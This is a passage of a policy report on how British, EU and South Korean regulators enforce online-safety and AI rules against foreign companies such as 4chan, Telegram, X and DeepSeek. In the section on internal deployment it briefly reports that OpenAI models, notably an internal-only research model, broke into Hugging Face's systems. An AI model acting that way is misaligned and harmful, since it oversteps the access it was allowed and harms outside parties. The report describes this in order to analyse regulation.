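| 19 March 2026 | Terms of service that did not explain how the site protects people from illegal content | £20,000 | £100, until 1 June 2026 at the latest |

The daily penalty from the first decision reached its limit of £6,000, which brought the total to £546,000. The daily penalties from March could add at most another £48,000. These limits weaken the pressure over time, as in the Locatefamily.com case.

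Ofcom could establish most of the March breaches without 4chan's help. Anyone in Britain can open the site, see whether it checks visitors' ages and read its terms of service. Ofcom can also estimate a company's revenue if the company refuses to disclose it, but it cannot estimate the contents of an internal document in the same way. It could fine 4chan for not producing a risk assessment and conclude that 4chan had not carried out a proper one, but the fines did not give Ofcom an assessment to read. A regulator that wanted an AI developer's test results would have the same problem.

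The case took little staff time. It used the equivalent of 0.9 to 2.6 full-time staff a month from July 2025 to March 2026, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) of 17 April. Ofcom would not disclose what it had spent on lawyers.

### The lawsuit in Washington

On 27 August 2025 4chan and Lolcow, the American company that runs the forum Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Both companies said they had no staff, servers or operations outside the United States. They asked the court to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them.

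The companies relied on three amendments to the US Constitution, according to Taylor Wessing (2025): the First on free speech, the Fourth on unreasonable searches, and the Fifth on self-incrimination. The last two matter particularly for information notices, because a company that hands over its own risk assessment may be giving the regulator evidence against it. The companies also invoked Section 230, a US law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post.

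Their other main argument, as Katten recount, was that the notices had no legal effect in America because Ofcom had e-mailed them instead of sending them through the mutual legal assistance treaty between Britain and the United States. According to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) of 6 April, it had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses by late February, none of them under the treaty. The treaty concerns criminal matters, and a regulator's request is not ordinarily a criminal matter. But the objection has some force, because ignoring an Ofcom notice is an offence, and 4chan alleged that its notice mentioned arrest and up to two years in prison.

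Ofcom replied that the First Amendment restrains only the American government. It also maintains that the Act protects people in Britain and does not require platforms to restrict what people see elsewhere. In Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026), its enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, compared the rules to those that bar any company, wherever it is based, from selling unsafe toys to British children. The comparison is a fair defence of Britain's right to make the rule, but it is less helpful on enforcement, because customs officers can stop a container of toys at a port, whereas Ofcom needs a court order before internet providers will block a website.

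Ofcom asked the judge to dismiss the case because it is part of the British state, and American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from being sued. The companies answered that this protection does not cover commercial activity.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that Contreras rejected the commercial exception because Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses do not do. He wrote that the companies had failed because they had gone to court with "a sword against Ofcom" when American law offered them only a shield. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the Constitution.

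4chan could use the shield if Ofcom ever tried to collect its fines in America. The judge observed that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and that they need not enforce foreign penalties in any case. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) emphasizes these remarks and points out that neither side had raised the question of penalties. The remarks do not bind other courts, but they are consistent with the established rule against collecting foreign fines. 4chan therefore has good reason to think that its money in America is safe, even though it lost its case.

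4chan's constitutional argument is weaker against the largest fine, £450,000 for not having age checks for pornography. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires such checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, so an American judge might decide that the British duty is compatible with the US Constitution. The judge could still refuse to collect the fine because it is a foreign penalty.

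### Who has paid

Ofcom's results against other companies are not much better. Griffiths (2026), who runs its online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers. Two providers had paid fines totalling £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed.

Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee. Four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors and three were still running unchanged, according to an account of the hearing quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Dawes said that Ofcom would eventually have to give up on collecting a fine if foreign courts stood in its way. Byrne presents this as an admission of defeat, but Dawes did not concede that the Act stops applying to foreign sites.

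Griffiths attributes the low payment rate partly to Ofcom's choice of targets. Its early cases mostly concerned small services that posed particular risks, and the vast majority of these were abroad. When a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. When it has none, Ofcom may have to work with foreign police and private investigators to find out who owns the company and what assets they have. Some companies have registered in places that ask for little information about owners, apparently to make this harder.

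Ofcom seems to have started thinking late about how to collect its fines. In April 2026 it told a member of the public that it held no strategy documents or risk assessments about collecting fines from overseas companies with no British assets, and had not corresponded with the Treasury or any other government department about the chances of collecting from 4chan. It did hold legal advice on the question, which it kept confidential, so it was aware of the difficulty. By October it had begun work on recovering the unpaid fines.

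However, Ofcom has more influence than its unpaid fines suggest. Katten reports that Kiwi Farms blocked British users and Ofcom suspended its inquiry, so Ofcom kept most British visitors off the forum without collecting any money. Byrne writes that roughly 200 American platforms received Ofcom's orders and only four refused, all his clients. He is probably counting the 197 notices, and a company can receive more than one. Many of the recipients may also have had British offices. Still, if he is roughly right, most American companies answer Ofcom's questions, although no American court has ever forced them to.

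Companies with more at stake in Britain challenge Ofcom in British courts. Meta, X and TikTok contested its demands for data on how they moderate content, but lost because they had not shown that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

### Why 4chan is still online in Britain

Ofcom had apparently not asked a court to block 4chan by late October 2026. It can do so only if a breach is continuing. 4chan seems to meet that condition, since it has publicly refused to comply, but a court would also have to agree that the case was serious enough.

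Byrne says his client, 4chan, has already taken the possibility of a block into account and is willing to accept it. He accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block the site but objects to making an American company help, which a block would not do because British internet providers would carry it out. He also expects people to get around a block with VPNs. Brazil's experience with X suggests that a block can still remove most of a site's audience, but 4chan does not seem to value its British audience enough to change its rules.

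Ofcom cannot use this power against some other sites at all. Griffiths explains that Ofcom cannot get an order against a company just because it has not paid a fine. If a site blocks British visitors or adds age checks, the breach ends and Ofcom no longer has grounds for a court order, even if the company never pays the fine for its earlier breach. The site could later readmit British visitors, and Ofcom would have to start again.

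Griffiths suggested to the committee that courts be allowed to order measures against companies that do not pay, and against sites that have left Britain but could easily return. Griffiths also suggested that Ofcom be allowed to extend an order to copies of a blocked site without going back to court, and to obtain temporary orders on less evidence. Ofcom currently has to show that a breach is likely before it can get a temporary order, and this takes nearly as much evidence as getting a full one.

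The case for allowing blocks over unpaid fines is fairly strong, because they would give a company that wants to return to Britain a reason to pay. But the power would also let Ofcom block a site that now obeys the law, which would harm users who have done nothing wrong. Temporary orders on weaker evidence are riskier, since Ofcom might cut off a lawful service before anyone had examined its defence. Byrne writes that Parliament considered and rejected such powers when it passed the Act.

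### Ofcom and AI services

Ofcom has used the same powers against a few AI services. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 for not answering an information request. Itai Tech runs a "nudify" site that uses AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The site reportedly blocked British visitors. In early 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, the provider of a companion chatbot, over age checks for pornography.

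Both cases concern children's access to pornography, which is only part of the harm. An age check keeps a 14-year-old off a nudify site but does not protect the women whose photographs adults upload to it. Blocking British visitors does not fully protect them either, because someone abroad can still make a fake nude of a person in Britain.

The Act also fits chatbots badly, because Parliament wrote it mainly for services that let people see each other's posts or search the web. A chatbot that only talks to its user may offer neither. In the case of Grok, Ofcom could investigate X, where people were posting the sexualised images they had made, but said in February 2026 that it could not investigate images made with the separate Grok app. According to Ofcom (2026), X has since sent the regulator a first quarterly report on how the platform deals with suspected hate and terror content. Ofcom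 was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in mid-October.

Ofcom can deal with platforms more easily than with the makers of image tools. In September 2026, it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). A large platform with British staff and income has to take that warning seriously, even if the company that made the image tool cannot be found.

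### Resistance from the American government

A provider's home government usually does nothing when a foreign regulator pursues the provider, but the American government has begun to actively oppose European regulators. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. According to Katten, members of Congress had also called for Australia's online safety regulator to testify about threats to free speech.

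The visa restrictions work much like Britain's threat to arrest managers who travel there. They personally penalize the people behind the rules, though they cannot cancel a fine or an order. None of the five worked for Ofcom, but its staff could reasonably wonder whether they might face restrictions too.

Two bills in Congress would go further. In October 2026, the GRANITE Act was before both the House and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act was before the House. Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, says either bill would remove the immunity of foreign censors and let Americans who receive their orders sue them in federal court. Legislators in Wyoming and other states have proposed similar laws.

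Neither federal bill had become law by late October. If one had been in force, 4chan's lawsuit would probably have survived, since the judge dismissed it on immunity grounds and noted that Congress could choose a different rule. The existing protection, a 2010 federal statute on foreign libel judgments, is much narrower and does not let anyone sue a foreign regulator.

Even with such a law, 4chan might have trouble collecting damages. Ofcom probably owns little in the United States, and a British court would be unlikely to make it pay an American judgment for doing its job under British law. 4chan would then be in Ofcom's current position, with a judgment from its own courts and nothing to seize. The threat of a lawsuit could still make a regulator more cautious, especially a small one that would have to pay American lawyers to defend itself.

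It is uncertain how far these measures would protect AI developers. Supporters intend them to counter censorship, so they fit best where a regulator tries to control what a chatbot tells people. For example, many Americans would see an order to stop Grok from explaining how to harm oneself as a restriction on speech. A rule that a developer must secure its model against theft, or report serious accidents, has much less to do with speech.

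Requests for safety tests fall somewhere in between. A British or European regulator would say it only wants to know whether the product is dangerous. But 4chan treated a request for a risk assessment as an attack on its constitutional rights, and an AI developer could make the same argument if the tests concerned the text its model will produce.

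## The Digital Services Act: representatives, fines and court-ordered blocking

Like the British law that 4chan is resisting, the EU's Digital Services Act applies to services run from abroad, allows large fines and lets a court block access to a service as a last resort. It also requires a foreign service to appoint a representative in the EU, whom regulators can hold liable for the service's breaches.

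The Act covers intermediary services, which carry or store information for other people. They include internet providers, web hosts, app stores and social networks. The Act also has rules for search engines. In each member state, a regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator oversees enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the platforms and search engines that it has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

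### Representatives who can be liable

Article 13 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires providers that offer intermediary services in the EU but have no establishment there to appoint a legal representative in one of the member states where they offer those services. Regulators can send their decisions to the representative instead of the provider. The provider must give the representative enough authority and resources to cooperate with regulators and comply with their decisions.

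The article also makes clear that regulators can hold the representative liable for "non-compliance with obligations under this Regulation", a point lawyers disputed under the GDPR. The provider remains liable as well. Giving the representative more authority partly answers the English judge's practical objection in the LexisNexis case, but a hired firm in Brussels is still unlikely to control a foreign company's software.

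As under the GDPR, the representative may have few assets to seize, because Article 13 requires no minimum capital or insurance. The maximum fine is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, and the article does not specify how much of it the representative might have to pay. No regulator appears to have held a representative liable under the Act in any public case.

Article 56 determines which country enforces the Act. The table shows the rule for services that the Commission has not designated as very large.

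| What the provider has in the EU | Who enforces the Act | Whom they can pursue in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A company or office | The member state of its main establishment | The provider, through its local staff and assets |
| Only a representative | The member state where the representative is | The representative |
| Neither | Every member state | Nobody, unless the provider has assets there |

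If a provider does not appoint a legal representative, a coordinator that wants to act must first notify the Commission and the other coordinators. After that, the other member states may not open a case over the same breach.

A company with European customers has a good reason to appoint a representative, because it can then choose the representative's country and avoid facing 27 possible regulators. But a fine is about as hard for 27 regulators to collect as for one if the company has no money anywhere in the EU.

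### Telegram's representative in Brussels

Telegram, a messaging service headquartered in Dubai, chose Belgium for its legal representation in May 2024, according to Euronews (2024). Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* names the representative as European Digital Services Representative (EDSR), a Brussels firm that accepts requests from authorities in English and French. EDSR took on a large and controversial client despite the risk of liability, though its terms are not public.

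Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to the European Parliament that the appointment made the Belgian coordinator responsible for Telegram. The coordinator is BIPT, Belgium's telecommunications regulator, which says it shares the work with the media regulators of the country's French, Flemish and German-speaking communities (BIPT, 2025).

Belgium was not ready to supervise Telegram. Member states had until February 2024 to name their coordinators, but BIPT was still waiting for its official appointment after Telegram had chosen EDSR as its representative, according to Babel's *A regulator will appear in the EU*. AWO, a Brussels data rights agency, expected supervision to be extremely difficult because Telegram was "the platform that cooperates the least with governments".

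The public results so far are modest. By June 2025, BIPT had received about ten complaints under the Act, most of them about Telegram, according to Euronews (2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) reported that BIPT had also received an order from Estonia's coordinator to remove EU-banned Russian channels still available on Telegram. It is unclear whether Telegram removed them. BIPT does not seem to have announced a fine or a formal decision against the company under the Act.

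Other countries have some influence over how BIPT handles Telegram. Under Article 58, a coordinator that suspects a breach affecting its own residents can ask BIPT to investigate, and BIPT must reply within two months. If it does not, the board of coordinators can refer the matter to the Commission. The Commission can then ask BIPT to review the case, but it can't take over supervision of a service of Telegram's size.

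The European Commission could supervise Telegram directly if the service had 45 million users in the EU. Telegram claimed 41 million in February 2024, and Euronews was still reporting the same figure in June 2025. The company also argued that fewer users than that counted toward the threshold, because only some of its functions might qualify as an online platform. Regulators can ask Telegram to explain and justify its count, but Telegram holds the data.

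### When a court can block a service

Under Article 51, a coordinator can ask a court to restrict access to a service only after its other measures have failed. Once it has exhausted its other powers to end the breach, it can require the provider's management to adopt an action plan, make sure the company carries it out, and report back. It can do this only if the breach is unremedied or continuing and is causing serious harm that no other power in EU or national law could prevent.

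If that fails too, the coordinator can apply to a court in its own country for a temporary restriction. It must consider that:

- the provider has not sufficiently complied with the demand for an action plan;
- the provider has not remedied the breach, or the breach is continuing, and it is causing serious harm;
- the breach involves a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety.

Before applying, the coordinator must describe the measure it wants, name the companies that would carry it out, and give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The provider, those companies and anyone else with a legitimate interest can take part in the court case. The order must be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, and must not unduly restrict access to lawful information. The order covers the service concerned or, only if that is not technically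 feasible, the website or app on which the breach takes place.

The restriction lasts four weeks. The court can allow the coordinator to extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions set by the court. For each extension, the provider must still have failed to take the necessary measures. The coordinator must also conclude that the restriction does not unduly limit access to lawful information, considering how many users it affects and whether they have adequate alternatives. Once the extensions run out, the coordinator has to apply to the court again.

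For the very large services, Article 82 lets the Commission ask the national coordinator to start this process. The Commission must first exhaust its own powers and give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. The breach must also persist and cause serious harm that no other power could prevent. The coordinator then acts under Article 51, so the condition about a criminal offence appears to apply here too.

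That condition rules out most of the disputes regulators have had with foreign AI companies. Storing users' data in China, refusing to hand over safety tests or leaving a fine unpaid would not normally be a crime that threatens anyone's life or safety. A coordinator therefore could not use Article 51 to block a service over unpaid fines, the way Brazil blocked X. Other EU or national laws may give courts wider powers.

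The limits protect users better than Brazil's order did, because a court must hear from affected people and consider how many of them would lose access. But they also make a block slow to obtain and easy to avoid, since a company can make small changes at each stage and argue that the regulator still has other powers to try. A block might also apply in only one country. If a Belgian court ordered Belgian internet providers to block Telegram, people in Spain could probably still use it.

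### The €120 million fine against X

X has an Irish subsidiary that runs the platform for users in Europe, and the platform is large enough for the Commission to supervise directly. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. Pingen notes in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) that this was the first time the Commission had found a company in breach of the Act.

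The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about whether an account was genuine, kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements, and failed to give researchers access to public data. Bellissens explains in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Commission based the size of the fine on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches.

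X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to intervene on X's side, according to AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). A senior department official, Brett Shumate, accused the Commission of trying to control American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", as Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission replied that it had a solid case and a sovereign right to make laws that protect Europeans.

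Shumate's description would fit 4chan better than X, which has a company in Dublin and millions of European users. The description would be more persuasive if the department objected only to the Commission pursuing X's American parent.

It is unclear whether X has paid the fine. While contesting the decision, it offered to change its practices. On 15 July 2026 the EU announced that it had accepted X's plan, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the plan covers transparency and researchers' access to data. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reported that X has six months to carry it out, which gives it until about mid-January 2027.

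Article 75 of the Act makes such a plan easier to check than most promises foreign companies have made to regulators. The company has to commit to an independent audit of its changes, name the auditors and describe their methods. If it fails to deliver the plan or the audit report, or does too little to carry out the plan, the Commission can fine it up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. These penalties grow with the company's turnover, unlike Ofcom's daily penalties against 4chan.

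### The Grok investigation

In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's sexualised images. It concerns a duty that applies only to very large services, which must assess the serious risks that they and their related systems create for society, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce those risks.

The legal scholar Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of the three annual reports X had published on these risks mentioned Grok. In one report, X acknowledged that people who share images of child sexual abuse try to evade controls, but still rated the spread of such material as a low risk. Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok generated at least 23,000 sexualised images of children that appeared on X.

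She finds that Grok comes in three variants, and argues that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. This argument is strong for the version inside X, where people can ask Grok to alter a photograph and post the result. It is less clear for the separate Grok app, which was beyond Ofcom's powers. The Commission may be able to go further because European law also covers a platform's related systems.

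The investigation was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Malaysia had blocked Grok and restored it within two weeks, but it largely relied on X's assurances, whereas the Commission has to present its findings, let the company see the evidence and respond, and produce a decision that will survive an appeal. Still, an investigation this slow does little for people whose photographs are being misused now, though the Act lets the Commission order interim measures that a company must follow while an investigation continues.

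### What an Irish company changes

The Commission can question X's staff in Ireland and inspect its offices there. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual income or turnover for giving false or incomplete information or refusing an inspection. BIPT can question EDSR about Telegram, but EDSR probably knows little about how Telegram's engineers design the app or why they made a particular choice.

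The Commission can also ask a member state to enforce a fine, generally within five years of the decision becoming final. If X loses in court and does not pay, Ireland can enforce the fine against the assets of X's Irish company without needing an American court. This may explain why X has gone to court and submitted a plan, while Clearview ignored most of its European fines.

However, the Irish company has not made it much easier to find out how Grok works. X decided what to include in its risk reports and left Grok out. According to Vergnolle, internal documents indicated that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The Washington Post published this information, but the reports X had to produce under the Act did not include it. The people who design Grok and choose its safeguards work mainly in the United States, out of reach of the Commission's inspectors.

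X could also close its Irish company, as it closed its Brazilian office in 2024. It would then have to appoint a representative under Article 13, and the Commission would keep its powers even if X refused. But under Article 82, the Commission sends a blocking request to the coordinator of the country where the provider has its main establishment or its representative, and the article has no rule for a provider with neither. X would give up a lot by leaving, because European advertisers and users are worth more to it than to Clearview or 4chan.

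### Does the Act cover chatbots?

These powers are useful against an AI developer only if its product is an intermediary service. Italy's communications authority thought DeepSeek's chatbot might be one, but the consumer authority disagreed.

The definitions in Article 3, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), give some support to both authorities. Hosting means storing information that users provide, at their request. DeepSeek stores its users' questions and uploaded files, so it resembles a web host in this respect. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites, and returns results in any format. A chatbot that looks up web pages and summarises them arguably does this too.

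However, hosts and social networks mainly handle other people's content, while a chatbot writes its own answers. The Italian case was about false statements that DeepSeek's model might produce, not statements that users had uploaded. Treating chatbots as hosts might even let their developers claim a host's protection from liability for text their own models wrote. A court could reject that claim because the protection covers only information that users provide.

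The consumer authority had good reason to continue whichever view was right. Article 25 of the Act bans deceptive design on online platforms, but the ban does not apply to practices that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. The authority was investigating DeepSeek for a practice of that kind.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), which brought it under the Act's strictest rules. It was the first chatbot designated (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026) and apparently remains the only one. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to children, mental health and public security.

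The decision is based on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. OpenAI counted 159.1 million users of that function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), OpenAI had been reporting under the Act's general rules for search engines since 2024. It did so through its Irish company, so the designation will not test whether the Commission can enforce the Act against a chatbot developer with no office in the EU.

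The designation strengthens the Italian communications authority's argument. If ChatGPT is a search engine when it searches the web, DeepSeek's chatbot may be one when it does the same. Article 13 applies to intermediary services of any size, so DeepSeek would then need a legal representative under the Act even if it had fewer than 45 million users. This representative would be in addition to its GDPR representative in Vienna, and could be liable for DeepSeek's breaches of the Act.

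It is unclear whether the Act covers ChatGPT conversations that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine of AWO see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too. Vergnolle makes much the same argument about Grok and X. The Commission's decision on Grok could therefore help determine how much of ChatGPT it can examine.

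## Local representatives for AI companies in EU and South Korean law

DeepSeek has a representative in Vienna for the GDPR and may need another under the Digital Services Act. The EU AI Act can require a third, called an authorised representative, who must keep technical documents about a company's AI model and check that the company obeys the law. South Korea introduced a rule on local representatives for foreign AI companies in January 2026.

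### What an authorised representative has to do

Article 54 of the AI Act requires providers established outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they place a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

The provider makes the appointment in a written mandate, which has to empower the representative to:

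- check that the provider has drawn up the model's technical documentation and met its other duties for general-purpose models;
- keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market;
- give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, any information needed to show that the provider complies, if the office gives reasons for its request;
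- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model, including when another company has built it into a product.

The authorities can write to the representative in addition to or instead of the provider, so they do not have to deliver documents abroad.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. A GDPR representative keeps records of how a company uses personal data, which contain little about how a model works. If a provider stops answering letters or leaves the European market, the AI Office could still get the documentation from the representative, who keeps a copy for ten years. But the provider writes the documentation, and a representative who took no part in the training cannot easily tell whether it is accurate.

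For a model with systemic risk, the representative must also check that the provider has met its obligations to evaluate the model and carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Friedl, in a commentary for the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that a representative may need access to a wide range of internal documents to confirm this. The provider must enable the representative to carry out its tasks, but Article 54 does not list the documents the provider has to hand over. A provider might offer only a signed statement that it had tested the model, and the representative would have to decide whether to accept it.

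If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the EU AI Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The office could learn of a breach it would not otherwise have discovered, but it would also lose its contact in the EU when it needed one. Article 54 sets no deadline for appointing a replacement and has no rule for what happens, when a mandate ends, to the copy of the technical documentation that the representative must keep for ten years.

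The article also does not require the representative to be independent of the provider. An American developer could probably appoint its own Irish subsidiary, which would be unlikely to report its parent company to the AI Office. An outside firm would find it easier to report the provider, but it would lose a client and might put off others.

### High-risk systems and the importer's check

Article 22 contains a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which are either part of products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, or intended for one of eight sensitive areas, including education and employment. The table compares the two rules, using the European Commission's *Article 22* for the details on high-risk systems and Wilson Sonsini for the postponed dates.

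| | General-purpose models (Article 54) | High-risk systems (Article 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| What the representative checks | The technical documentation and whether the provider has met its duties for these models | The technical documentation, the provider's declaration that the system meets EU rules, and whether the provider has completed the required assessment |
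| What the authorities can request | Anything needed to show compliance | The same, including the system's automatic logs if the provider controls them |
| Whom the representative tells when it ends the mandate | The AI Office | The national market surveillance authority and, where relevant, the body that certified the system |

Article 23 also requires importers of high-risk systems to make sure that the provider has appointed a representative. An importer is an EU business that puts a foreign company's system on the market under that company's name. Suppose a German firm imports Chinese software that ranks job applicants. The German authorities might struggle to penalise the Chinese developer, but they can fine the importer, which has an address and assets in Germany. The importer therefore has a reason to refuse software from a developer without a representative.

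This check does not help when a foreign company sells directly to European customers over the internet, because there may be no importer. Article 54 doesn't require anyone to make a similar check for general-purpose models. But a European company that builds a product on a foreign model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules, including the duty to appoint a representative. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. Such a company may be reluctant to complain about a supplier it depends on.

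### Which representatives can be fined

A representative under the Digital Services Act can be liable for the provider's breaches, while a GDPR representative is liable only for breaching its own duties, according to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines. Under the AI Act, the representative's liability depends on what the provider sells.

Friedl writes that regulators can fine authorised representatives, because they are among the "operators" the Act regulates and Article 99's penalty provisions list them. But the relevant part of Article 99, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, penalises breaches of "obligations of authorised representatives pursuant to Article 22", which covers only high-risk systems.

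Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models and does not mention representatives. The European Commission's *Article 101* shows that this was still true of the text as of 27 July 2026, after the EU had amended the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, divides the penalties in the same way. Friedl therefore appears to be right about high-risk systems but wrong about general-purpose models.

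The EU AI Act does not make the representatives of general-purpose model providers liable to fines. National law might, since Steptoe notes that member states will set further rules on penalties. But the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and a court might not let a national authority go beyond the Act by punishing a representative.

The two kinds of representative will therefore have different incentives. A representative for a high-risk system can be fined for failing to end its mandate despite signs of a breach, so it has good reason to examine a company's documents before agreeing to represent it. A representative for a general-purpose model has a broader duty to check the provider's compliance but apparently faces no fine under the Act for neglecting that duty, and it loses its fee if it reports the provider. It may still be careful to protect its reputation, especially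 if it represents other companies before the same regulators.

Even for high-risk systems, the fine may be small. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A representation firm with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €30,000.

Fining the representatives of general-purpose providers in this way would probably be an improvement. It would give them a reason to do their checks carefully without making them pay for a client's mistakes. Having to pay for those mistakes was the main objection to holding GDPR representatives liable.

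A provider that refuses to appoint a representative risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover under Article 101. Friedl writes that the authorities can also restrict a system or model whose provider has no representative. The Commission would have the usual difficulty collecting the fine from a company with no assets in the EU.

Another gap arises if a representative gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider for this only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The provider could argue that it was not at fault because the representative made the mistake, and the Commission apparently could not fine the representative.

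### When a provider needs a representative

A provider needs a representative before it places its model on the EU market. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explained what counts as placing a model on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists the Commission's examples, which include offering a model through a cloud service, putting it in a public repository, copying it onto a customer's own computers, and building it into a website chatbot.

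DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it had not entered the Italian market, although people in Italy could still use its website. A company that made the same argument under the AI Act would have to explain why the Commission's chatbot example did not apply to it. It could still take the argument to court, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

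Sometimes a developer supplies its model to another company outside the EU, which builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. Under the guidelines, the developer is normally still the model's provider and has to appoint the representative. But if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider.

A Chinese developer could thus exclude the EU in its licence and leave the duty to a Singaporean company that puts the model into an app for Europeans. The exclusion is reasonable if the developer really does not want European business. But the Singaporean company would be a poor substitute for the developer from the AI Office's perspective, because it did not train the model and may know little about how the developer tested it.

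The Act's deadlines also affect how soon the AI Office has someone to contact. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would be among these models. For new models, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations in training, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. This may happen before training is complete, as Freshfields notes, but the provider needs a representative only by the time the model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore know about a powerful foreign model for months before its developer has a representative in the EU.

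Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines contain little about providers' obligations during this development phase, although the Commission had promised to clarify them.

### Models used only inside a company

Companies often use new models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Unreleased models can cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

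A provider needs a representative for such a model only if it has placed the model on the market, and it appears not to have done so. The Act covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market. Its definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

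According to Pistillo, the best argument for covering internal models comes from recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model usually has to be part of a system to do useful work inside a company. For example, a model that writes code needs access to the company's files and a way to run programs.

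Pistillo also considers a broader argument that any use of a model in a provider's business counts as placing it on the market. This is less convincing because it would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats separately.

Recital 97 exempts providers from their duties for models they use for purely internal processes, as long as these processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines take a similar approach. The duties would probably still apply to a model that helps a company run its customer service in Europe or screens European job applicants.

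A model that helps a company develop its next model is harder to classify. The Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The company could argue that it was doing research, and the Commission could reply that the company was building a product for sale. The Commission seems to have the better argument if the company uses the model to write the software behind its paid services, but a model that only runs experiments could be exempt.

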